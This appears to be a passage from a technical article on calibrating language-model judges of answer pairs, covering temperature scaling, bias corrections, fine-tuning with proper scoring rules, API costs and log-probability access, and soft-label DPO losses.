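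Li and colleagues used votes from personas played by Gemini-2.5-Flash instead of human votes because few existing datasets have enough annotators per pair. There were seven personas. An everyday user appeared four times as often as each of the six specialists, who included a technical expert, one who favored concision and one who looked for nuance. The "population" is therefore a weighted mixture of seven instructions to a single model. Increasing the weight on concision would change the correct score for many pairs, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

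A low error in the table therefore means that a judge predicts Gemini's persona votes well. This is a useful test of which kind of score comes closest to a known distribution, but weak evidence about which comes closest to human preferences.

The calibration column needs more caution than the squared error because it uses majority labels. Li and colleagues also dropped the pairs that split five to five, for which 0.5 is the right score. If the minority share averaged 0.10 on the remaining pairs, a judge that reproduced every vote share would have a calibration error of 0.10, worse than Gemma's 0.087. The squared error is the better measure for readers who want population shares.

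### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, makes all of a judge's scores less extreme (or more extreme) by the same rule. It converts each score $s$ to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$, and converts back:

$$s_T=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right).$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. The developer chooses the $T$ that minimises the average negative log of the corrected score for the winning answer, over a held-out set of labelled pairs.

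Suppose a judge gives its preferred answer 0.98 on every held-out pair, and that answer wins 80% of the time. The log-odds of 0.98 are 3.89 and those of 0.80 are 1.39, so the best $T$ is $3.89/1.39$, or about 2.8. The same $T$ turns 0.90 into 0.69 and 0.70 into 0.57. With 200 labelled pairs, the observed 80% is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way, so $T$ could be between 2.2 and 3.6. A few hundred labels therefore give a useful but imprecise correction.

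When a judge answers immediately, the $T$ in temperature scaling is a sampling temperature. The corrected score equals the share of votes the judge would give if the developer sampled it at temperature $T$.

The labels used for fitting determine what the corrected score estimates. Suppose 70% of people agree with the judge's preference on each of ten pairs. If each label is one person's vote, the judge matches about seven of the ten labels, and fitting $T$ brings its scores to about 0.70. If each label is the majority preference, the judge matches all ten, and fitting pushes its scores towards 1. A developer who wants the scores to estimate the share of people who prefer each answer should therefore fit $T$ to individual votes or to the shares themselves.

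By its formula, temperature scaling cannot change which answer a judge prefers or how the judge ranks the pairs by confidence. If the judge gives 0.98 to both clear cases and evenly split ones, they will still have the same score after scaling. Temperature scaling also cannot change a score of exactly 0 or 1, because the log-odds are infinite. Ten votes out of ten stay at 1.0 for every $T$ unless the developer first smooths the vote share, for example to 11/12.

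Li and colleagues applied temperature scaling and two other corrections to the token probabilities.

| Token probabilities | Gemma, mean squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, mean squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
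| Batch calibration | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.213 |

Rescaling the token probabilities with one fitted constant cut their squared error by 28% for Gemma and 34% for Qwen. The corrected token probabilities then beat the uncorrected written probabilities with reasoning on both measures for both judges. Correcting only one of the two gives the token probabilities an advantage. A developer could rescale the written probabilities in the same way, but Li and colleagues do not report results for that.

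Temperature scaling also lowered Qwen's measured position bias, but it didn't make the verdicts more consistent. The two scores for a pair, one from each order, should add up to 1, and the average discrepancy fell from 0.34 to 0.20. It fell only because all the scores moved towards 0.5, and two scores of 0.5 always add up to 1. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, both before and after the correction.

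### Correcting a lean towards one label

Contextual calibration and batch calibration address a different fault. A judge may favour the label "1" whatever the answers contain, and both methods estimate that lean and subtract it. If $b$ is the score that the judge gives to "1" when there is nothing to choose between the answers, the corrected score is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{s}{1-s}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\right).$$

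In contextual calibration, the developer measures $b$ by giving the judge a prompt without content, such as one with "N/A" in place of the text. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60 there, a score of 0.80 on a real pair becomes 0.73. This correction helped Qwen but made Gemma worse on every measure. Gemma's agreement with the majority fell from 80.7% to 77.5%, and the discrepancy between its two orders rose from 0.19 to 0.32. This is probably because a judge's lean on an empty prompt can differ from its lean on real answers.

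Batch calibration estimates $b$ from the judge's average score for "1" over many real pairs. It assumes that the better answer comes first about half the time. If a developer always lists a new model's answers second and they win 65% of comparisons, batch calibration will treat part of that real advantage as bias and remove it. The assumption always holds if each pair is shown in both orders.

In Li and colleagues' test, batch calibration hardly changed the squared error or calibration error of either judge. It lowered Qwen's discrepancy between the orders from 0.34 to 0.21, but almost no change occurred in how often the two verdicts matched. Batch calibration subtracts one constant, which corrects the average lean, but position bias varies from pair to pair. Swap averaging handles each pair separately but requires a second call. Neither method corrects overconfidence, so a developer who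 removes the lean still needs to fit $T$ afterwards.

### Training a judge to write probabilities

The other option is to change the judge itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen to include a probability in their replies, using two methods that need different kinds of data.

Supervised fine-tuning needs several votes on each pair. The developer writes an example reply containing the observed vote share, such as 0.7, and training raises the probability of that exact text. Li and colleagues did this with and without reasoning in the reply. For the version with reasoning, Gemini wrote the demonstrations to justify a vote share it had already been given.

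This training treats a number as a string of tokens. When the target is 0.7, the loss depends only on the probability the judge gives to the tokens of "0.7". A judge that puts the rest of its probability on 0.6 gets the same loss as one that puts it on 0.1, although 0.6 is a much better estimate.

Reinforcement learning needs only one binary label per pair. The judge writes 32 replies for each pair, a script reads the probability $p$ from each reply and computes a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. With $y=1$ if answer 1 won and $y=0$ if it lost, the Brier reward is

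$$R=1-(p-y)^2.$$

The log reward is $\log p$ when answer 1 wins and $\log(1-p)$ when it loses. Li and colleagues kept $p$ between 0.001 and 0.999 because $\log 0$ is infinite. They gave replies without a readable number the lowest possible reward under either rule.

### Why single labels are enough

It may seem odd that a judge could learn to write 0.7 from labels that are all 0 or 1. If answer 1 wins with probability $p^*$, the identity for the expected Brier score gives an expected reward of

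$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1-p^*(1-p^*)-(p-p^*)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the judge's $p$, and it is zero when $p=p^*$. This reward is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives a higher average reward than reporting any other number. The log reward is also strictly proper.

Many natural rewards are not proper. The table compares the Brier and log rewards with a reward of $1-|p-y|$, which is also higher when $p$ is closer to the label $y$. The entries are expected rewards when the true probability is 0.7.

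| Judge writes | Brier reward | Log reward | $1-\lvert p-y\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −2.07 | 0.70 |

The Brier and log rewards are highest at 0.7. The reward based on absolute distance keeps rising up to 1.0, so training with it would push the judge to be certain about every pair where a majority prefers one response.

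The judge is trained on individual wins and losses, not on the 0.7 itself. Ten similar pairs include about seven wins and three losses, and the single number that gives the highest total reward across them is 0.7. This works only if the judge treats similar pairs alike, because a judge that memorised each pair's label could get the maximum reward by writing 0 or 1 every time. Li and colleagues went through the data only once, which leaves little opportunity for memorising.

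Their proof also implies that if the judge writes different numbers for the same pair in different calls, the expected Brier reward falls by the variance of those numbers. For example, if the correct probability is 0.7, a judge that writes 0.5 in half its replies and 0.9 in the rest is right on average, but its expected reward is 0.75 instead of 0.79. The reward therefore pushes the judge towards writing the same number for a pair each time, even when its reasoning text differs.

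### Results of the training

| Judge | Gemma, mean squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, mean squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature-scaled token probabilities, no training | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
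| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both judges. The Gemma results do not support Li and colleagues' claim that their fine-tuning beats every baseline on all metrics. Temperature scaling and the original Gemma's uncorrected written probability with reasoning both have a lower calibration error than any of the four fine-tuned Gemma judges. Temperature scaling also has a lower squared error than three of the four. Its calibration error is 0.005 lower than that of the best fine-tuned Gemma judge, which is probably within the noise for 1,000 pairs. For Qwen, all four fine-tuned judges have a lower calibration error than temperature scaling.

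Compared with uncorrected token probabilities, the best fine-tuned Gemma judge lowered the squared error by 0.040, and temperature scaling alone lowered it by 0.032. For Qwen, the reductions were 0.088 and 0.060. Anyone with a few hundred labelled pairs and access to log-probabilities can therefore get most of the improvement through temperature scaling.

Unlike rescaling, fine-tuning changes the verdicts. Agreement with the majority rose from 80.7% to 87.1% for Gemma and from 73.8% to 85.8% for Qwen. The share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose to about 90% for both judges, from 80% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen with token probabilities. Li and colleagues trained the judges on every pair in both orders, reversing the label when the answers were swapped, which helps explain the gain in consistency.

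The log reward did worse than the Brier reward, even though the same probabilities maximise both in theory. Li and colleagues suspect that the log reward's heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable. If a judge gives an answer a 0.99 probability of winning and it loses, the Brier reward is 0.02, close to its minimum of 0, while the log reward is −4.6, so a few such cases can dominate an update.

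### Many pairs or many votes per pair

Both kinds of training used 50,000 votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget, labeling many pairs once is more efficient than labeling fewer pairs several times. But the main comparison changes both the training method and the data, so it cannot show which change caused the difference in results.

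An extra experiment with Qwen partly separates the effect of the training method from that of the data. Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The resulting judge agreed with the majority more often than the original Qwen and was better calibrated, but it did worse than the judge trained with the same method on 50,000 single labels. More pairs therefore gave better results when the method was held constant, although a single pass over 5,000 pairs also gives the judge a tenth as much training. The paper does not report supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 single labels, which would complete the comparison.

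There is a statistical reason to expect the same result. Suppose a judge treats a group of similar pairs alike and has to learn their average preference probability from $B$ votes, with $m$ votes on each pair. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{mV+W}{B},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true probabilities within the group and $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. Extra votes on the same pair reduce only the noise in that pair's own share, while a new pair also adds information about how pairs differ. With $V=0.04$ and $W=0.20$, ten votes per pair give 2.5 times the variance of one vote per pair. The argument counts only the cost of votes, so it weakens if good pairs are hard to come by. It also does not apply to the test set, where several votes per pair are what make it possible to measure squared error.

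### Tests with human votes

Li and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned judges on human data, though mostly on verdicts instead of probabilities. The PandaLM test set has about 1,000 pairs, each with verdicts from three human experts. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the experts' majority on 73.2% of pairs, against 66.5% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The comparison does not include the original Gemma and Qwen, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also claim that the training does no harm on tasks with a correct answer. The fine-tuned judges scored 46.6% and 44.9% on JudgeBench, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 44.6%, but without their scores before training, it is unclear whether the training lowered them.

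A smaller test compared the judge's average probabilities with human preferences. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, people preferred the answer from the older Gemma 1.0 over that from Gemma 1.1 43.4% of the time. Estimates from different versions of the Qwen judge ranged from 30.8% to 74.0%, and the closest was 36.6%. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning brought the estimates closer to the human figure. An average over 900 pairs can be nearly right while most of the individual scores are wrong, so the test is weak evidence of whether a score of 0.7 on a particular pair is accurate.

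### Judge uncertainty and human disagreement

Rescaling a judge's scores keeps the pairs in the same order, so it can produce good population shares only if the judge's uncertainty is a sign that people disagree. This is worth checking before correcting the scores.

In an appendix to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi computed the rank correlation between the spread of the human votes and the spread of the judge's token distribution for the 961 MT-Bench pairs with more than one human vote. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge was least certain on exactly the pairs where people disagreed most.

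| Format | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Two ratings in one reply | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Naming the better answer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Wang and colleagues describe these correlations as weak, but the human data would limit even a perfect judge's correlation, because each pair has only 2.6 votes on average. If half the pairs divided people evenly and half divided them 90 to 10, with two votes on each, the votes would disagree on 50% of the even pairs and 18% of the others. A judge that classified every pair correctly as even or 90 to 10 would still reach a correlation of only 0.34 with the observed disagreement. GPT-4o's 0.27 may therefore be better than it looks, but Llama's values near zero when it names the better answer are poor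 even allowing for this limit.

The correlations also depend on what people are rating. On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with several human ratings per answer, GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence, but at about zero for complexity and verbosity. On a related set of pairwise preferences, severe position bias left no correlation.

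Wang and colleagues also tested whether a judge's full distribution resembles the distribution of human answers. They measured how far probability must move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness ratings, GPT-4o's full distribution was 0.188 away from the human one, compared with 0.218 for its single most likely rating. For Llama, the figures were 0.219 and 0.259. On MT-Bench preferences, the full distribution had little or no advantage over the single most likely answer. These results suggest that token probabilities carry some information about human disagreement, but the gain over a single rating is modest.

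The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with emotions such as annoyance or gratitude. They collected 40 replies per comment from each model and computed the entropy of the labels, a measure of how spread out they are. The table shows how well each model's entropy tracked the human entropy. It also gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and human labels, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

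| Model | Correlation of entropy | Divergence | Divergence after best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same kind of labels | 0.47 | 0.30 | not tested |

The commercial models did no better at tracking disagreement than the open models with 8 billion parameters. RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model, did about twice as well after training on human labels from the same dataset. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the 2,000 comments come from the same corpus as its training data, and the paper does not mention excluding comments used in training.

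Inoshita and colleagues also tried three corrections. Temperature scaling lowered the divergence by only 1 to 4%. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape from the model's rates to the human ones, lowered it by 11 to 14% for three models but raised it for Qwen3-8B. None of the corrected models came close to RoBERTa. Temperature scaling had a large effect in Li and colleagues' test, where there were only two answers and overconfidence made up more of the error. With 28 emotions, a model can be wrong about which labels people use, and flattening its distribution does not correct that.

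A judge can keep its average error low by staying near the middle of the scale, even if it can't predict which cases people disagree on. Inoshita and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low divergence to cautious predictions, such as overusing "neutral", and not to being better at predicting how people differ. On a second dataset with numerical ratings, Qwen3-8B again had the lowest average error, and its ratings varied about half as much as the human ones.

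These results concern emotions, where readers can reasonably choose several labels at once, so they may not carry over to preferences between two answers. They are still relevant to the choice of correction because the model trained on human votes in the same domain did best. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training on a target distribution can do more than rescaling.

### Reasoning and opinion surveys

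Models trained to reason may be worse at predicting disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared 60 experimental setups on three annotation tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Predictions got worse when models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Asking models trained with ordinary human feedback to think step by step improved their predictions. Training on problems with a single right answer may teach a model to settle on one answer even when people disagree. If so, the most capable current judges, most of which reason before they reply, would need more correction than their accuracy suggests when they are used to estimate the share of people who prefer each answer.

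One way round this, used in research on opinion surveys, is to ask the model for the distribution directly. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared token log-probabilities with percentages the model wrote out for each option and with sequences of 30 sampled answers written in one reply. In their simplest test, which asked the model to imitate a biased coin, the percentages and the sequences were both much better calibrated than the log-probabilities. Meister and colleagues call this a knowledge-to-simulation gap, meaning that a model may be able to state a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it.

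The same pattern holds for opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities usually concentrate on fewer answers than people's opinions do, and cites Meister and colleagues' analysis, in which written distributions did best of the three methods. A preference judge can be asked for the equivalent, the percentage of a named group that would choose answer 1. Meister and colleagues' finding agrees with Li and colleagues' result that a written probability with reasoning had the lowest error before correction, although Li and colleagues' prompt asked only for the probability that one answer was better and named no group.

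Correction can make log-probabilities more competitive with the other two scores. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) fitted regression models that map a language model's distribution to the human one. With small Llama models, corrected log-probabilities gave the closest match to human opinion in 10 of 24 settings. Adding a few examples to the prompt did not help consistently.

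When the regression was fitted on two survey datasets and applied to a third, it also improved alignment in 86 to 93% of settings, depending on which dataset was held out. Human votes on one kind of prompt may therefore help correct scores on another kind, but the paper still recommends collecting a few labelled examples from the domain where the scores will be used.

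## What each method costs and which models allow it

The three kinds of score differ widely in price, and some of the strongest judges do not allow token-probability scores at all. Hosted providers charge by the token, at one price for the input a model reads and a higher price for the output it writes. The cost of scoring a set of answer pairs is

$$\text{pairs}\times\text{orders}\times\text{samples}\times(\text{input tokens}\times\text{input price}+\text{output tokens}\times\text{output price}).$$

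"Samples" means replies per order, so ten votes split evenly between the two orders count as two orders and five samples. Reasoning text counts as output, even when it is hidden. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, the total used for billing includes reasoning tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses GPT-6 Sol to score 60,000 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. The instructions take 300 tokens, the user's request 200 and each of the two answers 500, which makes 1,500 input tokens per call. The judge writes one token for a bare verdict, ten for a probability in a marked field and 500 if it reasons first. In autumn 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

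| Method | Calls | Input, dollars | Output, dollars | Total, dollars | Cents per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no reasoning | 120,000 | 360 | 1 | 361 | 0.6 |
| Written probability, no reasoning | 120,000 | 360 | 12 | 372 | 0.6 |
| Written probability, with reasoning | 120,000 | 360 | 600 | 960 | 1.6 |
| Ten votes, with reasoning | 600,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,800 | 8.0 |

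When the judge answers immediately, input accounts for nearly all the cost, and a written probability costs only 3% more than a token-probability score. When the judge reasons first, output accounts for most of the cost. An output token costs five times as much as an input token here, so output costs as much as input at 300 output tokens, and models trained to reason can write far more than that. At 3,000 tokens per reply, the written probability would cost $3,960 and the ten votes $19,800.

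The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of method. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the family, costs a twentieth as much as Sol for both input and output, so ten Luna votes with reasoning come to $240, less than a single token reading per order from Sol. Prices also change quickly, so the totals in the table will soon be out of date, though the formula will still apply. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and GPT-6 Luna was then priced at half that or less.

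### Paying less for the same calls

Labelling a training set is rarely urgent, so the easiest way to save money is batch processing, where the developer submits many requests together and waits for the results. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists it at half the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 models. If the same discount applies to GPT-6 Sol, every total in the table halves.

A single request can also return several votes. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 completions per request, and OpenAI charges for the generated tokens of all of them, which implies that it charges for the prompt only once. Not every model accepts every setting, so this needs to be tested on the chosen model. With five completions per order, the input cost of the ten votes drops from $1,800 to $360, and the total from $4,800 to $3,360. The saving is proportionally much larger if the judge votes without reasoning.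 Ten such votes per pair cost $1,806 as separate calls and $366 with five completions per request, which is almost the same as the cost of reading the token probabilities.

Prompt caching, in which the provider stores the processed start of a prompt for reuse, gives a similar saving for separate calls. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt and a tenth of the input price to reuse it. The input for five calls with the same prompt then costs $1.25+4\times0.1=1.65$ times as much as the input for one uncached call. In the example, this brings the cost of the ten votes to $3,594.

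Caching works only up to the first token that differs. The two orders differ from the start of the first answer, so the model must process the answers separately for each order. A developer who varies the wording or persona between calls can keep the answers cached by putting the varying part after them. Newer OpenAI models store prompts by default, so a developer who sends each prompt only once may pay the extra 25% for storage that no later call uses. Setting the cache mode to "explicit" and marking nothing for storage turns caching off.

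### Which models return log-probabilities

In OpenAI's documentation from late 2026, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability options unless a setting called reasoning effort is "none". Two of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not offer "none". *Using GPT-5.4* describes the same restriction for older models.

| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
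| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No, the request raises an error |
| GPT-4o | Yes, until the model shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini models on Vertex AI | Yes, though access has varied |
| Open-weight models | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |

Where OpenAI allows log-probabilities, it returns at most 20 alternatives per token. If the token the model wrote is outside the top 20, the interface reports its log-probability as −9999, which a script will convert to a probability of zero without raising an error. Much of the evidence on token probabilities comes from GPT-4o, and its shutdown means that nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat those experiments on that model.

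Log-probability features do not always work as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later test with 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of log-probabilities was empty whenever the request required a fixed data format. For developers who want token probabilities, a plain one-token verdict is therefore the safer format to request.

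Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Google Cloud's documentation describes one field that turns them on and another that sets the number of alternatives. According to LangChain, a software library that connects to Gemini, that number can be from 1 to 20. One user complains in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access came and went for almost a year, and another found the fields missing from Google's newer Interactions interface. These are individual reports, and Google may have fixed the problems since, but they are a good reason to try a few dozen pairs on the exact model and interface before planning a large job.

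Open-weight judges have none of these limits, because the developer runs the model and can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues computed their token-probability scores from the raw scores that Gemma and Qwen gave to "A" and "B". The developer can also let an open model finish its reasoning and then read the probabilities for the verdict token, which OpenAI does not allow with its own reasoning models. The developer pays for machine time instead of a fee per token. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour and speed of 10,000 tokens a second, a rented machine would read the 180 million input tokens in the example in five hours, for $15.

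### When a provider withholds log-probabilities

Losing token log-probabilities matters less for a judge that reasons first, because the verdict token's probability usually adds little information beyond the verdict itself. The judge can also still write out a probability, which in the example costs a fifth as much as ten votes.

OpenAI's restriction also covers temperature, so a developer who collects votes from GPT-6 Astra has to accept the company's sampling settings. The vote share then shows how often the judge repeats a verdict at that temperature. Temperature scaling on labelled pairs can partly correct the vote share afterwards.

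A judge that answers immediately gives the developer more options. If the interface returns only the log-probability of the token the judge wrote, that is often enough. For example, if the judge writes "1" with a probability of 0.80 and rarely writes anything except the two labels, "2" must have a probability of about 0.20. If the interface returns no log-probabilities but does return several completions per request, the developer can count many votes instead. A hundred one-token votes per pair, fifty in each order, would cost $420 at GPT-6 Sol's prices, compared with $361 for the token probabilities. The standard error of the vote share would be at most 0.05.

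Another method uses logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's raw score before sampling. At temperature zero, the judge switches from "1" to "2" when the number added to "2" exceeds the difference between the two raw scores. If the switch happens at 1.39, the token-probability score is $\sigma(1.39)=0.80$. A binary search over the range −10 to 10 locates the switch to within 0.02 in ten calls. This is far more precise than ten votes, but it works only if the provider accepts both logit bias and temperature zero, and the model applies the bias exactly. OpenAI warns that the effect varies by model.

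### The price of a human label

A person has to read the request and both answers, which total about 900 words in the example. At 240 words a minute, that takes nearly four minutes and costs $1.25 at a wage of $20 an hour. These figures are assumptions, and they leave out recruitment, training and quality checks. The cost would be much lower for two short jokes and much higher for two legal opinions.

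At $1.25 each, one human vote on each of the 60,000 pairs would cost $75,000, about 78 times as much as having the judge write probabilities with reasoning in both orders. The gap is so wide that the exact price of a human vote hardly matters. A person on the same wage would have to decide in about three seconds to match the judge's 1.6 cents per pair.

A human vote, however, is direct evidence of what people prefer, while collecting more judge votes does not remove the judge's bias. A sensible compromise is to score every pair with the judge and collect some human votes to correct its scores. Five hundred human votes, which would cost $625 on these assumptions, would be enough to fit a temperature with useful precision.

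### More pairs or more votes per pair

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect several votes on each pair or spread the votes over more pairs. If votes are the only cost, one vote per pair gives the most precise estimate for a group of similar pairs, and Li and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. In practice, each pair also costs money before the judge votes, because somebody has to write the prompt, generate two answers and have the judge read them.

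Let $f$ be that cost per pair, $c$ the cost of each vote and $m$ the number of votes per pair. As before, $V$ is the variance of the true preference probabilities within the group and $W$ the average of $p(1-p)$. A budget $C$ buys $C/(f+mc)$ pairs, so the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(V+\frac{W}{m}\right)(f+mc),$$

which is smallest at

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{W}{V}\cdot\frac{f}{c}}.$$

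Extra votes are therefore worth buying when pairs are expensive compared with votes, or when votes on the same pair vary a lot compared with the differences between pairs. The table uses GPT-6 Sol's prices. Writing two 500-token answers costs 1 cent, reading the pair in both orders costs 0.6 cents, and each reasoned vote adds 0.5 cents.

| Situation | $W$ | $V$ | $f$, cents | $c$, cents | Best number of votes |
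|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that often changes its verdict | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Judge that repeats its verdict in about 95% of calls | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| People vote on generated answers | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 | 125 | 1 |
| People vote, and a specialist writes each prompt for 50 dollars | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5,001 | 125 | 14 |

The formula gives values below 1 in the second and third rows, so the best choice there is one vote, the minimum. With a judge, collecting one vote in each order is still safer, because the formula does not account for position bias. In the first row, two votes per pair raise the variance by 12% compared with four, and ten votes raise it by 22%, so relying on rough estimates of $V$ and $W$ adds little variance.

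A new pair does not always need new answers. In the maternal-health data, the 20 candidate reward functions for each instruction can form 190 pairs. The 500 votes that the group collected on 50 of these pairs would have been enough to judge all 190 two or three times each. However, pairs that share a function are not independent, so they add less information than entirely new pairs.

Collecting more votes per pair was still reasonable for that project, because its robust training method would give every pair a margin of zero if each had only one vote. Repeated votes are also the better choice for test sets and for any pair whose individual score will decide something, such as whether to send the pair to a human reviewer.

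## Training on soft scores instead of binary labels from the same judge

A judge might give answer 1 a score of 0.95 on one pair and 0.55 on another. Rounding both scores to 1 produces binary labels, but training then treats a clear win and a near-tie alike. The judge has already produced the scores, so keeping them takes no extra work. An experiment to test whether keeping them also produces a better model has to use the same judge, prompts and answers for both kinds of label and change only the rounding. Otherwise, a difference between the trained models could come from a difference between the judges.

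The result also depends on how the loss function uses the score. Conservative DPO uses a score of 0.7 as a target for the model, geometric DPO uses it as a weight on the pair, and DPO-PRO treats it as an estimate that may be wrong.

### The score as a target

Conservative DPO trains directly on the expected loss $p\,\ell_1+(1-p)\,\ell_2$, which written out is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h).$$

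Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note to protect against wrong labels, using one fixed target, such as 0.9, for every pair. *C2-DPO* (2025) places it in a wider family of methods that treat preference training as classification, where DPO learns from hard labels and conservative DPO from soft ones. Replacing the fixed target with the judge's own score adds information about each pair that a fixed target lacks. A score of 0.7 sets the target reward gap to 0.85, and training reduces the gap if it exceeds that value.

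### The score as a weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* keeps the shape of the DPO loss and changes what goes into it. Let answer 1 be the one that the judge prefers, so $p$ is at least 0.5. The method replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, $\pi(y_1)^{p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-p}$, and the loser's with the mirror image, $\pi(y_1)^{1-p}\,\pi(y_2)^{p}$. It ignores the constants that would make these averages proper probabilities. After taking logarithms, the difference between the two is $2p-1$ times the original difference, so the loss becomes

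$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big).$$

In geometric DPO, a score of 0.7 multiplies the gap by 0.4. At a score of 1 the loss is plain DPO, and at 0.5 it is constant, so the pair has no effect. The model's odds on that pair can still change as it learns from other pairs, whereas conservative DPO pulls them toward the reference model's odds.

For any score above 0.5, the geometric loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so geometric DPO, like binary DPO, has no finite gap at which the loss is lowest. The score only changes how strongly each pair influences the model's updates.

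### The score as an uncertain estimate

DPO-PRO, the robust method that Kim and colleagues tested on the maternal-health data, starts from the idea that the score itself may be off. Among the probabilities inside its margin around the score $q$, it trains on whichever gives the current model the highest loss. The loss is linear in the probability, so the worst case is always at one end of the range:

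$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } \ell_1\ge\ell_2,\\[2pt] \max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } \ell_1<\ell_2.\end{cases}$$

With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, the margin is 0.145. DPO-PRO then trains on 0.845 if the model currently leans towards answer 2, and on 0.555 if it leans towards answer 1. The margin is zero for a score of 0 or 1, so $\hat p=q$, and rounding the scores first reduces DPO-PRO to plain DPO.

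Kim and colleagues show that the robust loss equals the ordinary expected loss plus a penalty on overconfidence. Since $\ell_1-\ell_2=-h$, the penalty has a simple form. Wherever the range stays between 0 and 1,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|h|.$$

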